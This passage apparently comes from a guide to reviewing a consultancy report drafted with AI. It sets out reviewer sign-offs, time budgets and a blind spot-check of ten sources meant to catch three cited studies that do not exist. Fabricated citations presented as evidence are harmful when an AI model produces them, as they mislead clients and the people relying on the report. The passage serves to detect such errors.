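The number of sign-offs hasn't changed, but each now has a stated meaning. The consultant should discover that three of the studies do not exist. One of them was the only support for the claim that closing warehouses rarely delays deliveries, so the partner then has to ask for better evidence or drop the claim. If anyone changes a figure after the finance specialist has finished, it goes back to the specialist.

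Suppose each of the five originally spent an hour on the report. Under the new plan, the consultant spends 140 minutes, the colleague 80, the finance specialist 60, the partner 50 and the client's project manager 30. The total rises from five hours to six. Most of the extra work falls on the consultant, who saved the most time by using AI. The partner's share also limits the firm's queue, because a partner with five hours a week for this work can take on only six such reports.

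The plan still depends on the consultant's honesty, so the colleague checks ten sources without seeing the consultant's results. If the consultant had opened none of the sources, ten chosen at random would include at least one of the three imaginary studies 59% of the time. The colleague can improve those odds by starting with any source that is the only support for a major claim. In this report, that includes the imaginary study about delays.
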